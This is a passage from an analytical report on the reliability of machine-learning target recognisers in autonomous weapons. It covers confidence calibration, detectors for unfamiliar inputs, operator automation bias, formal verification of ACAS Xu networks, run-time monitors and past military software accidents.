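In November 2026, the states in the convention agreed to start drafting international rules. American and Russian opposition prevented a treaty mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). For now, each state decides how much testing a retrained weapon needs before its troops use it.

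## What an operator can diagnose in the time available

Testing never finds every error, so armies also rely on the people who supervise a weapon to notice when its recogniser is wrong. Perrow observed that operators of complex systems work from indirect information, as the crew at Three Mile Island did with the pressurizer reading. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies his theory to weapons and warns that operators can only infer hidden interactions and may reject a correct reading that contradicts their idea of how the system works.

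An operator supervising a learned recogniser usually sees video with a box around an object, a label such as "tank" and a score. At close range, the video is good evidence, and the operator can overrule a label that is plainly wrong. At 1 kilometre, the average range of onboard recognition that CSIS reported from Ukraine, the video may show very little. If a camera spreads 640 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, a tank 7 metres long covers about 4 pixels. Zooming in to 10 degrees raises this to about 26. When the image is too coarse to judge, the operator has only the label and the score, which both come from the network that may be wrong.

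### Confidence scores

A score is useful to an operator if it drops when the network is likely to be wrong. The usual measure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort a model's answers into groups with similar scores, compare the average score in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accᵦ − confᵦ|

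Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, accᵦ is the share of correct answers in the group, and confᵦ is the group's average score. Suppose a recogniser labels 100 objects. It gives 60 of the labels a score of 0.9, and 48 of those (80 percent) are correct. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.6, and 26 of those (65 percent) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

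Even a perfectly calibrated score does not identify individual errors. If a model correctly labels 90 of 100 objects that it scored 0.9, the operator knows that about ten labels are wrong, but all 100 have the same score on the screen.

A US Air Force experiment from 2021 produced a misleading confidence score. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* attributes the account to Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The experimental program performed well at first, when its data showed one surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. When given data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time. Simpson found its confidence more worrying than its accuracy: "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time."

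That sentence could mean that the average score was 0.9, or that the program gave a high score to 90 percent of its answers. If 0.9 was the average, the ECE was at least 0.65, because the ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, however the answers are grouped. The evidence is a general's spoken summary with no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test with a second set of data. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

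An operator in that test would have had no warning from the score, but anyone who knew the training data could easily have found the cause by comparing the old viewing angle with the new one. A rule like Shaya's, which refers an image to an analyst when its angle is far from those in the training data, would have flagged every image from the second sensor.

Engineers can correct scores after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's class scores by one constant *T* before the softmax. In the earlier example with scores of 4, 2 and 1, a *T* of 2 lowers the probability of a tank from 84 to 63 percent. The method changes the confidence but never changes the label. Engineers choose *T* using a set of labelled images, and the same value then applies in clear weather and in snow.

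*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that correcting a network's confidence scores can backfire. Older image networks tended to be overconfident, and more so on unfamiliar images. Three newer ones were underconfident on familiar photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 percent of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. On distorted images, the newer networks' accuracy fell towards their low confidence scores, so their uncorrected calibration improved. Temperature scaling had removed this protective underconfidence, and on the most heavily distorted images it left another of the networks, EVA, with an ECE 0.034 higher than without correction.

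The Air Force result may therefore be worse than what a network of 2025 would produce. But most of this evidence comes from ordinary photographs, and Hekler and colleagues found that it did not apply well to medical images. On those images, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, among both older and newer models. Large errors also still occur. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECEs above 55 percent for uncorrected networks trained on photographs and then tested on sketches. Its correction often brought them below 15 percent.

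Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks for eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location. For a designer using a single network, the most reliable remedy was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the images used to correct its confidence scores. This improved the scores under shift but often made them worse on familiar images. Averaging three networks also helped, as did starting from a large pretrained model.

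### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that tries to flag inputs unlike those in the training data. One common type uses the recogniser's last hidden layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers. The detector flags an image if the distance from its list to the nearest list for a training image exceeds a threshold. Another type flags images on which the recogniser's highest class probability is low.

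Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested the distance method for the US Navy and Air Force in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained a network to recognise ten vehicle types in simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise, and set the threshold to flag about 1 percent of such images. They then tested four versions of the network, which differed only in their random starting values, on several other kinds of image.

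| Images | Share flagged, lowest to highest of four versions | How well the recognisers did |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | Well |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | Well |
| Real radar images, similar angle | 16–32% | Less well than on the simulated images |
| Real radar images, much steeper angle | 82–96% | Worse |
| Photographs of household objects | 100% | No correct answer exists |
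| Random noise | 100% | No correct answer exists |

The detector worked on photographs and noise, which are easy to tell apart from radar images of vehicles. On the cases that matter more, it flagged the clean simulated images far more often than the real ones, although the recognisers were more accurate on the clean images. On the steep images, the version with the most flags was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such a detector cannot replace a measure of accuracy. How familiar an image looks may not match how easy it is to recognise.

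This is partly because the detector relies on features that the recogniser learned for another purpose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aircraft, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The network had not learned the features that separate cats from dogs, because it did not need them to tell cats from trucks. Its last-layer features for the two animals therefore overlapped, and a distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A recogniser that has learned only tanks and trucks could similarly place a combine harvester among the tanks.

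Detectors based on confidence can give a low score to a blurred but familiar tank because it resembles a truck, and a high score to an object of an unknown type. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and ensembles do not remove this problem. Keeping only the most useful features could raise the performance of one distance method by more than 10 points, but choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar objects. The features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image also worked worse for others.

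Other recent tests support this. Noda, Miyai and colleagues write in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that detectors now score about as high as they can on the older tests, but that recent detectors struggle to varying degrees on three harder tests, and none is consistently the best. In radar, *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) notes that engineers usually set the detection threshold using a few test samples, and that the threshold becomes less accurate as more new types of target appear.

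### Ten warnings an hour

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false warnings if failures are rare. Suppose a recogniser examines 200 objects an hour and fails on one in 1,000, and a detector catches 95 percent of the failures but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other objects. The right-hand column of the table shows the same detector in snow, where the recogniser fails on one in ten.

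| Per hour | Normal conditions | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser failures | 0.2 | 20 |
| Correct warnings | 0.19 | 19 |
| False warnings | 9.99 | 9 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 1.9%, or 1 in 54 | 68% |
| Failures without a warning | 0.01 | 1 |

In normal conditions, an operator gets about ten warnings an hour, or 81 in an eight-hour shift, of which one or two are real. At a minute each, checking them takes ten minutes an hour, so the operator has enough time. But the operator learns from experience that warnings are usually false. Someone who dismissed every warning would miss the real ones and still be right 53 times out of 54.

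Raising the threshold makes each warning more likely to be real but lets more failures through. If the detector flagged only 1 percent of the good cases and caught 70 percent of the failures, there would be about two warnings an hour, and one in 15 would be real. To make half of the warnings real while still catching 95 percent of the failures, the designers would have to cut the share of good cases flagged from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

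In snow, the same warnings deserve much more trust, but the operator can't tell this from any single warning. The best clue is the rate, which rises from ten warnings an hour to 28. Over a quarter of an hour, the operator would see about seven warnings instead of two or three, and the recogniser would make five errors in that time. A harmless change in the picture could also raise the rate, to between 97 and 184 warnings an hour if the detector behaves like the one that flagged 48 to 92 percent of the clean simulated images.

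A program could instead estimate the recogniser's accuracy over a whole batch of unlabelled images, which would help a commander decide whether to use the weapon that day. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 collections of images that differed from the training data. The methods worked on some kinds of difference, such as artificial distortions, but not on all those that occur in the real world.

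### Heat maps and trust

A heat map shows which parts of an image most affected the network's answer. One way to make it is to cover each patch of the image in turn and record how far the score for that answer falls. If covering the turret lowers the tank score from 0.9 to 0.4 and covering the grass lowers it only to 0.88, the turret appears bright and the grass dark. On a computer that processes 30 frames a second, a grid of 20 by 20 patches takes about 13 seconds. Other methods calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel and take only a fraction of a second.

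Heat maps could expose a recogniser that relies on the ground instead of the vehicle, but they show where the network is sensitive without explaining why. If a map highlights an apparent turret, the network may have identified the vehicle correctly or mistaken a tractor's cab for a turret. Some maps are also unreliable guides to where the network is sensitive. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' trained weights with random ones. Several popular methods still produced similar-looking maps, so these maps could not have depended much on what the networks had learned.

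Explanations can also make people trust a wrong answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) asked people to judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with the help of a program about as accurate as they were. People and program together did better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no further gain. It made people more likely to accept the program's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The participants were not soldiers and the tasks involved text, so the effect on a drone crew could be much larger or smaller.

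Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and overlook evidence that it is wrong. UNIDIR cites research finding that people often do not look for contradictory information once they have accepted a computer's solution, especially under time pressure. A frequent example is the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. UNIDIR also warns that a safeguard can encourage people to take more risks, so a crew with a warning light may check its display less carefully.

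*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used an AI aid in an identification task set in a security context. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the aid. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to a weapon's software could be worse than none, although the sample represented the general public, not trained operators.

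Distrust is also harmful. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. A crew that has seen 53 false warnings has a similar reason to turn off the detector.

### Models and sensors that disagree

A system can also warn the operator when two networks or two sensors give different answers. This requires no estimate of confidence, but it fails when both are wrong in the same way. In the earlier example of error consistency, each network was right on 90 percent of the images, and both were wrong on 6 percent. If there are only two possible labels, the networks give the same wrong label on that 6 percent, so the operator gets no warning. They disagree on another 8 percent, and the first network is wrong in half of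 those cases.

In bad conditions, agreement between the networks is much weaker evidence that they are right. If snow raises each network's error rate to 40 percent and their errors stay as correlated as before, the networks disagree on 21 percent of the images and are both wrong on 29 percent. When they agree, they are wrong 37 percent of the time, up from 7 percent. An operator who has learned in clear weather to trust agreement would see nothing on the screen to show that it is now less reliable.

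Comparing two different sensors can give a better clue to the cause. If the thermal camera detects a tank and the radar finds nothing solid, a heated decoy is a reasonable guess. The crew can make this comparison only if the designers use late fusion and display both detectors' results.

Information from outside the sensors can reveal errors that don't show in the picture. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a proposal for software that would compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. The proposal followed a strike on a school in Iran, where the error was in target databases, not in a learned recogniser. The same comparison could catch a recogniser's error, such as labelling a school bus as a military truck, if the bus is parked at a school shown on the map.

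Each of these aids adds another part to the weapon. UNIDIR points out that redundancy can cause accidents, because extra parts create more chances for hidden interactions and make it harder for people to understand what is happening. For example, an update to the recogniser changes the layer that a distance-based detector uses, so the detector's old threshold may no longer be suitable.

### Seconds to decide

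How useful any aid is depends on how long the operator has before the weapon acts. A person working alone who examines 200 objects an hour has 18 seconds for each. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, a critical essay, says the US Air Force aims to hit 1,000 targets an hour with the help of AI. That would leave one reviewer 3.6 seconds per target. If a proper check takes two minutes, the Air Force would need 34 reviewers working without a break.

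An operator can notice in a few seconds that a label contradicts a clear picture, but can rarely work out why in that time, because that would mean considering the weather, the viewing angle, the software version and the state of each sensor. The cause matters even in the short term. If an odd reflection caused a tractor to be labelled "tank", the crew can reject the label and carry on, but if a new software version caused it, the next tractor will probably get the same label.

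Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their concern applies even to weapons that always wait for a person's approval. Air Force Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times has an operator make the final decision to strike. This protects against an error only if the operator can recognise it.

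An operator can check a network's output more easily when its task is narrow. Cropsey, an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, argued that with restricted uses people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. For example, an operator who knows that a road carries only military traffic can question the network's identification of a bus there, whatever its confidence score. This knowledge comes from the operation, so it remains useful if the network's behaviour changes.

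### Diagnosis after the event

A learned recogniser is much easier to study after an accident, when investigators have days or months instead of seconds. A network with fixed weights normally produces the same output from the same input, although UNIDIR describes machine-learning systems as stochastic. If the weapon recorded its camera frames and software version, engineers can run the same network on those frames and reproduce the error.

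Investigators can change one thing at a time. They could, for example, blank out the ground, remove the snow, swap the software version or turn the vehicle slightly. At 30 frames a second, testing 1,000 altered copies of a picture takes 33 seconds. Investigators cannot do this with a soldier who fired at the wrong vehicle. They can ask what the soldier saw, but memory is unreliable, and nobody can repeat the moment without knowing how it ended.

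Replay depends on what the weapon saved. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels takes about 1.2 megabytes uncompressed, so the last 18 seconds of a flight, at 30 frames a second, take about 660 megabytes. A small memory card can hold this, but a drone that explodes on impact destroys the card, and a drone whose link is jammed cannot transmit the pictures. Investigators may be left with blurred video from before the link failed. They also need the exact time of every reading, because if the fault was a short delay between two sensors, as in the tests that shifted lidar scans by one frame, replaying each sensor separately would show nothing wrong.

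Investigators never examine errors that nobody notices. If the video shows only a burning wreck and the log entry is "tank", nobody has an obvious reason to open the file. Replay therefore works best for accidents that someone reports, such as an attack on friendly troops, and worst for tanks that the recogniser missed.

Repeating an error under different conditions shows which conditions produce it. Explaining the error in terms of the network's weights is harder, because errors are difficult to locate inside a network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the AI company Anthropic has moved its research away from fully explaining networks, which has proven difficult, and towards uses that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. These include forensic investigation and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers described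 a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, presents the working hypothesis that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the design of an older image network, without changing its size or training data, and found 99 to 100 percent of the units in its last layer easy to interpret. If this holds for the recognisers in weapons, investigators could trace an error much further into the network than the earlier findings on superposition suggest, but they would still need to work out how those units combined to produce a particular wrong label.

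Engineers can make many repairs knowing only the conditions in which a weapon fails. If replay shows that a recogniser labels tractors as tanks whenever snow covers their wheels, engineers can collect pictures of tractors in that state, and commanders can stop using the weapon in snow until the next version is ready. When 50,000 drones run the same network, one recording can reveal a fault that they all share.

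## Where a learned component makes a weapon simpler

Replacing written rules with a trained network can remove interactions from a weapon as well as add them. *Accidents, Normal* notes that most systems avoid interactive complexity if they can and become more linear over time by design, as with the jet engine. A network that replaces thousands of rules may leave fewer places where something unplanned can happen.

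### Fewer rules to collide

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that ignores objects shorter than 3 metres, to exclude animals. A colleague later finds that blowing snow makes outlines look too long, and adds a rule that shortens every measurement by 20 percent when it snows. Each rule is sensible on its own, but in light snow, which doesn't lengthen outlines, a vehicle 3.5 metres long is measured as 2.8 metres and the weapon ignores it.

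A program with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs that could conflict in this way, and each new exception adds another 1,000 or so. A network trained on labelled pictures has no such rules. It takes in an image and produces a label, and engineers correct its errors by adding training examples instead of exceptions.

The interactions may simply have moved into the network, but they don't have to spread to the rest of the weapon if the network's output is narrow. The case for simplification is most convincing when the network has few inputs, its weights stay fixed, and its designers know the right answer for every situation in which it will be used.

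### A table turned into 45 networks

ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, comes close to meeting these conditions. It is not a weapon, but engineers have studied its networks unusually thoroughly. Its designers first produced a lookup table that gives the best advice for each combination of sensor readings. According to Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, a computer calculated the entries by optimisation, so the case shows whether a network is easier to manage than a huge computed table. That is a slightly different question from whether it is easier to manage than a tangle of handwritten rules.

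The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a problem for the certified computers that aircraft carry. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaced it with 45 small networks needing less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two further values determine which network runs: the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine. Each network has 300 units in six hidden layers and about 13,000 weights. It scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

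The small size made formal verification possible, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input, rather than only for the sample that testing can cover. Katz and colleagues wrote a solver, Reluplex, that searches for an input that violates the property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds.

The network is hard to verify because each unit outputs either its weighted sum or zero. Once the case for every unit is fixed, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which the standard simplex method can handle. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex lets units temporarily violate the either-or rule while it looks for a solution, then repairs them one at a time. It tries both cases for a unit only after repairing it five times. Often, settling about 10 percent of the units this way settled all the others.

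The table shows results for ten properties. The times are totals for all the networks tested, excluding searches that timed out.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Violated by 35 | 23 |
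| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| Other aircraft straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| Other aircraft sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
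| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| Other aircraft nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| Other aircraft far away, different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violation after "weak left" was a real discrepancy with the table. The developers planned to remove it by retraining, after which engineers would have to repeat the proofs for that network. Katz and colleagues also caution that their solver used rounded arithmetic, so its results are not strictly guaranteed.

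### Correct advice and a collision

All ten properties concern a single piece of advice. Bak and Tran asked whether the aircraft would avoid a collision if it followed the advice second after second. To simplify the problem, they assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from collisions to see whether any normal starting position led to one. They usually needed no more than a minute to find encounters in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at the same height.

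In one encounter, the system's own aircraft was already moving out of the other's path, and the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the recorded angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are two ways of writing the same direction. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. If they are right, a harmless convention for writing angles interacted with a network and the motion of two aircraft, which is the kind of unplanned sequence Perrow describes.

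Ordinary testing could easily have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number developers had used to evaluate the system. When the aircraft were losing vertical separation, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, so about 93 percent of batches would contain none.

Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the original table, so the result does not show that learning caused the collisions. Some of the encounters involved a slow aircraft and a fast one, where even better advice might have come too late. But the result does show that proving a property of a component does not prove it for the whole system.

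Bak and Tran also found a way to obtain a guarantee by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, which left a finite number of cases to check. They proved the rounded system safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, it was unsafe. They remark that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so the version that is easiest to verify is also the one most like the table the network replaced.

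### Why nobody can specify a tank

Verifiers can now attempt much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools and 3,618 problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks range from a few hundred weights to 138 million, and some classify images. A problem's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool solved it, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

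Besides being large, a tank recogniser is hard to specify. Katz and colleagues could define "straight ahead and approaching" with inequalities, such as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and an angle within 0.06 radians of zero, because each input was a meaningful quantity. A recogniser's inputs are pixels, and no known set of inequalities separates the images that show a tank from those that don't. If engineers had such a set, they could use it in place of the learned recogniser.

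A specification can instead require that small changes to a picture not change its label. Katz and colleagues checked a similar property at five points for a network from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. At one point, they proved in four hours that changing each input by up to 0.1 could not alter the network's advice. At another, changes of 0.05 could alter it. For a picture of a tank, such a proof would rule out many adversarial examples close to that picture. It would not cover the same tank with its turret turned, because turning the turret changes many pixels by a large amount. It also would not show that the original label was right.

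One of the competition's problem sets suggests a partial solution. It connects a network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance to a second network that examines them, so engineers can state the property in terms of distance instead of pixels. Engineers could do the same for tanks, but the proof would cover only the images that the first network can generate, which might not include a tank under a net in snow.

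### Accidents with conventional software

Conventional software, the alternative to a learned component, also has faults. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) examines how such software contributed to American military accidents and argues that theories about complexity overlook how armed forces buy software. A contractor typically follows a "waterfall" process, which runs from requirements through design to testing. Users try the system only near the end, when correcting a basic mistake costs too much.

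Ding's introductory example is the Patriot battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in 1991, when 28 American soldiers died in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Even a clock that is wrong by one part in a million would be off by 0.36 seconds after 100 hours, and a missile moving at 1,500 metres per second travels 540 metres in those 0.36 seconds. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause and had a remedy.

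The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* is harder to classify. The ship turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its commander had put the navigation system into backup mode, which allowed crew at different stations to take over the steering, and the crew became confused about which station controlled the thrust of which propeller. The system used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and its developers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in designing equipment for human use. Ding blames this lack of consultation but accepts that separate control of the two propellers added unnecessary complexity. Controls that alter one another's effects are also on Perrow's list of features.

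The same mixture appears in Ding's other two accidents:

- In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system had the correct altitude but did not display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer had argued for such a display. The system may also have transferred the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing, so that the crew asked about one aircraft and received data on another.
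- In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft and locked on to a third. Exercises had already revealed that the system was poor at identifying friendly aircraft. But when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, they could also produce false missile tracks, which Ding considers relatively unpredictable.

For contrast, Ding describes the software used to plan the 2021 airlift from Kabul. The Air Force's own developers had built it through repeated trials with users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the developers made several corrections within 12 hours, with advice from users.

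The procurement argument explains why known faults remained in these systems, but it does not replace Perrow's. Ding himself writes that poor development can be the reason a military fields a complex and tightly coupled system. *Accidents, Normal* notes that accident investigations generally ignore systems that had the same conditions but no accident, and Ding's evidence shares this weakness. He studies three accidents and one success, all American, so we cannot tell from his cases how often waterfall development leads to harm.

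Ding attributes none of these accidents to a trained model. The confusing controls, reassigned labels and false tracks occurred in software that people wrote by hand. Retraining a recogniser on pictures from its users resembles the repeated trials that Ding recommends, although it can also cause negative flips, in which the new version gets wrong what the old one got right. A contractor can train a network without consulting its future users as easily as it can write a program without consulting them.

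### What a run-time monitor can guarantee

Engineers can limit what a network does even if they cannot prove that it is correct. A run-time monitor is a separate, usually simpler program that checks a learned component during use and overrides it when a limit is crossed. It acts by itself, unlike a detector that warns an operator about unfamiliar images. The safety trip system on the X-62A test aircraft works on a similar principle.

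Suppose a learned policy flies a drone that must stay at or above 50 metres until an operator approves an attack. A monitor can switch control to a simple backup controller, which slows the drone's descent by 10 metres per second every second. If the drone is descending at 30 metres per second, stopping takes 30² / (2 × 10) = 45 metres. If the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to react, the drone falls another 6 metres, so the monitor must trigger the switch by 101 metres. This keeps the drone from falling below 50 metres whatever the network does, and engineers do not need to know why the network commanded the dive.

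This guarantee depends on the height reading, the backup controller and the assumed braking rate. If a heavier warhead reduces the braking to 8 metres per second every second, stopping takes 56 metres, and the drone drops about 11 metres below its limit. The monitor also needs a signal showing whether the operator has approved the attack, and that signal can be wrong too.

A monitor can check position, height, speed, elapsed time and whether a target lies inside a permitted area, but checking whether the target is a tank would require a second recogniser, with errors of its own. Monitors therefore give much firmer guarantees for learned steering than for learned recognition, yet weapons now in use rely on learning most clearly for recognition.

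### Safety devices that cause accidents

Perrow doubts that adding safeguards makes complex systems safer. *Accidents, Normal* points out that one of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. It also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and argued that redundancies may do more harm than good. Dulac and colleagues describe an example from the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

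Monitors can interact in the same way. Suppose a second monitor keeps the drone below 120 metres, out of the way of friendly aircraft. The first monitor takes over at 101 metres and makes the drone climb hard, which carries it above 120 metres. The second then makes it descend, perhaps steeply enough to trigger the first again. The drone swings up and down even though both monitors work as designed. If both use the same altimeter, one faulty reading also gives both the wrong altitude.

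Dulac and colleagues, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, accept that redundancy can cause accidents, but they argue that Perrow treats it as the only engineering solution when it is among the least effective and most expensive. Designers can also remove a hazard, separate parts that don't need to be connected, or use interlocks, which physically prevent an action under certain conditions. Many of these measures make a system simpler. They also don't require designers to foresee every cause of an accident, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing every way it might sink.

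An interlock with one sensor and one switch could keep the warhead from arming until the drone has flown a minimum distance from its launcher, which would protect the launch crew from every recognition error before that point. A smaller warhead reduces the harm from a wrong attack without adding any part. A monitor is an intermediate case because it doesn't duplicate the network's work, as redundancy usually does, but it still adds a part with its own connections. The reply therefore supports a single simple monitor much better than several that can override one another.

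### Cheaper proofs for written code

Small networks such as those in ACAS Xu used to have an advantage over large conventional programs because they were more practical to verify formally. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying conventional programs has quickly become easier. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found long-undetected bugs in the process.

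These proofs are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs, inputs below 64 megabytes and a model of one type of computer. They show that a program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. The Patriot's computer lost track of a missile without crashing, so a proof of this kind might not have revealed its timing error. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to specifying what the software should do and modelling its surroundings.

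Machine-written proofs still weaken the case for replacing rules with a network. A programmer who worries about 499,500 pairs of rules could ask for a proof that no combination shortens a vehicle below the minimum length. Monitors, interlocks and the formulas that combine sensor readings can all be specified the same way. AI also makes tools for verifying networks easier to build. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, and it was the runner-up in the 2026 competition. But even a better verifier can only check a network against a specification, and nobody has a specification of what a tank looks like.

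### Counting the connections

Engineers can test a claim that a learned component simplifies a weapon by counting the interfaces and shared dependencies before and after the replacement. An interface is a signal that one part passes to another. A shared dependency is anything that affects two or more parts at once if it fails or changes.

In ACAS Xu, replacing the table with neural networks saved a great deal of memory but removed few connections between the system and the rest of the aircraft. The table and the networks receive the same seven values and choose among the same five pieces of advice, and in both designs the previous advice influences the next.

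A weapon with a camera, a recogniser, a tracker and a rule that decides whether to fire could be built in three versions. In the first, the recogniser is written by hand and has three stages, which detect an object, measure it and match it to a template. In the second, one network replaces the three stages. The third keeps the network and adds a detector for unfamiliar images, which reads the network's last hidden layer, and a monitor that checks the weapon's position.

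| | Three written stages | One network | One network with detector and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to recogniser and tracker | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Between the recogniser's stages | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recogniser to tracker and firing rule | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| To and from the detector | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| To and from the monitor | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total interfaces | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Shared dependencies | 1 (camera) | 1 (camera) | 2 (camera, training images) |

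The network alone makes this weapon simpler, but the safeguards it needs add more complexity than it removes. If the written version also requires a position monitor, both versions have 8 interfaces, and the learned version has one more shared dependency. The learned version would compare better if the network replaced 20 stages instead of three.

The count weights a yes-or-no signal the same as a constantly moving box, so engineers should also record how much each signal can vary. It also includes only the connections that somebody has listed. To look for others, engineers can change one part at a time, such as the camera or the network's weights, and record which other parts behave differently. If a new camera changes how the monitor responds and the diagram shows no line between them, the list is incomplete.

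## Accidents involving learned perception, step by step

Few weapon accidents have been publicly shown to result from a learned component, so the most detailed evidence comes from self-driving cars. Like a weapon, a self-driving car uses sensor data to recognize objects and predict what they will do, and it steers and brakes based on the results. It also records what its software does, so investigators can reconstruct an accident at intervals of a fraction of a second.

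### A changing label in Tempe

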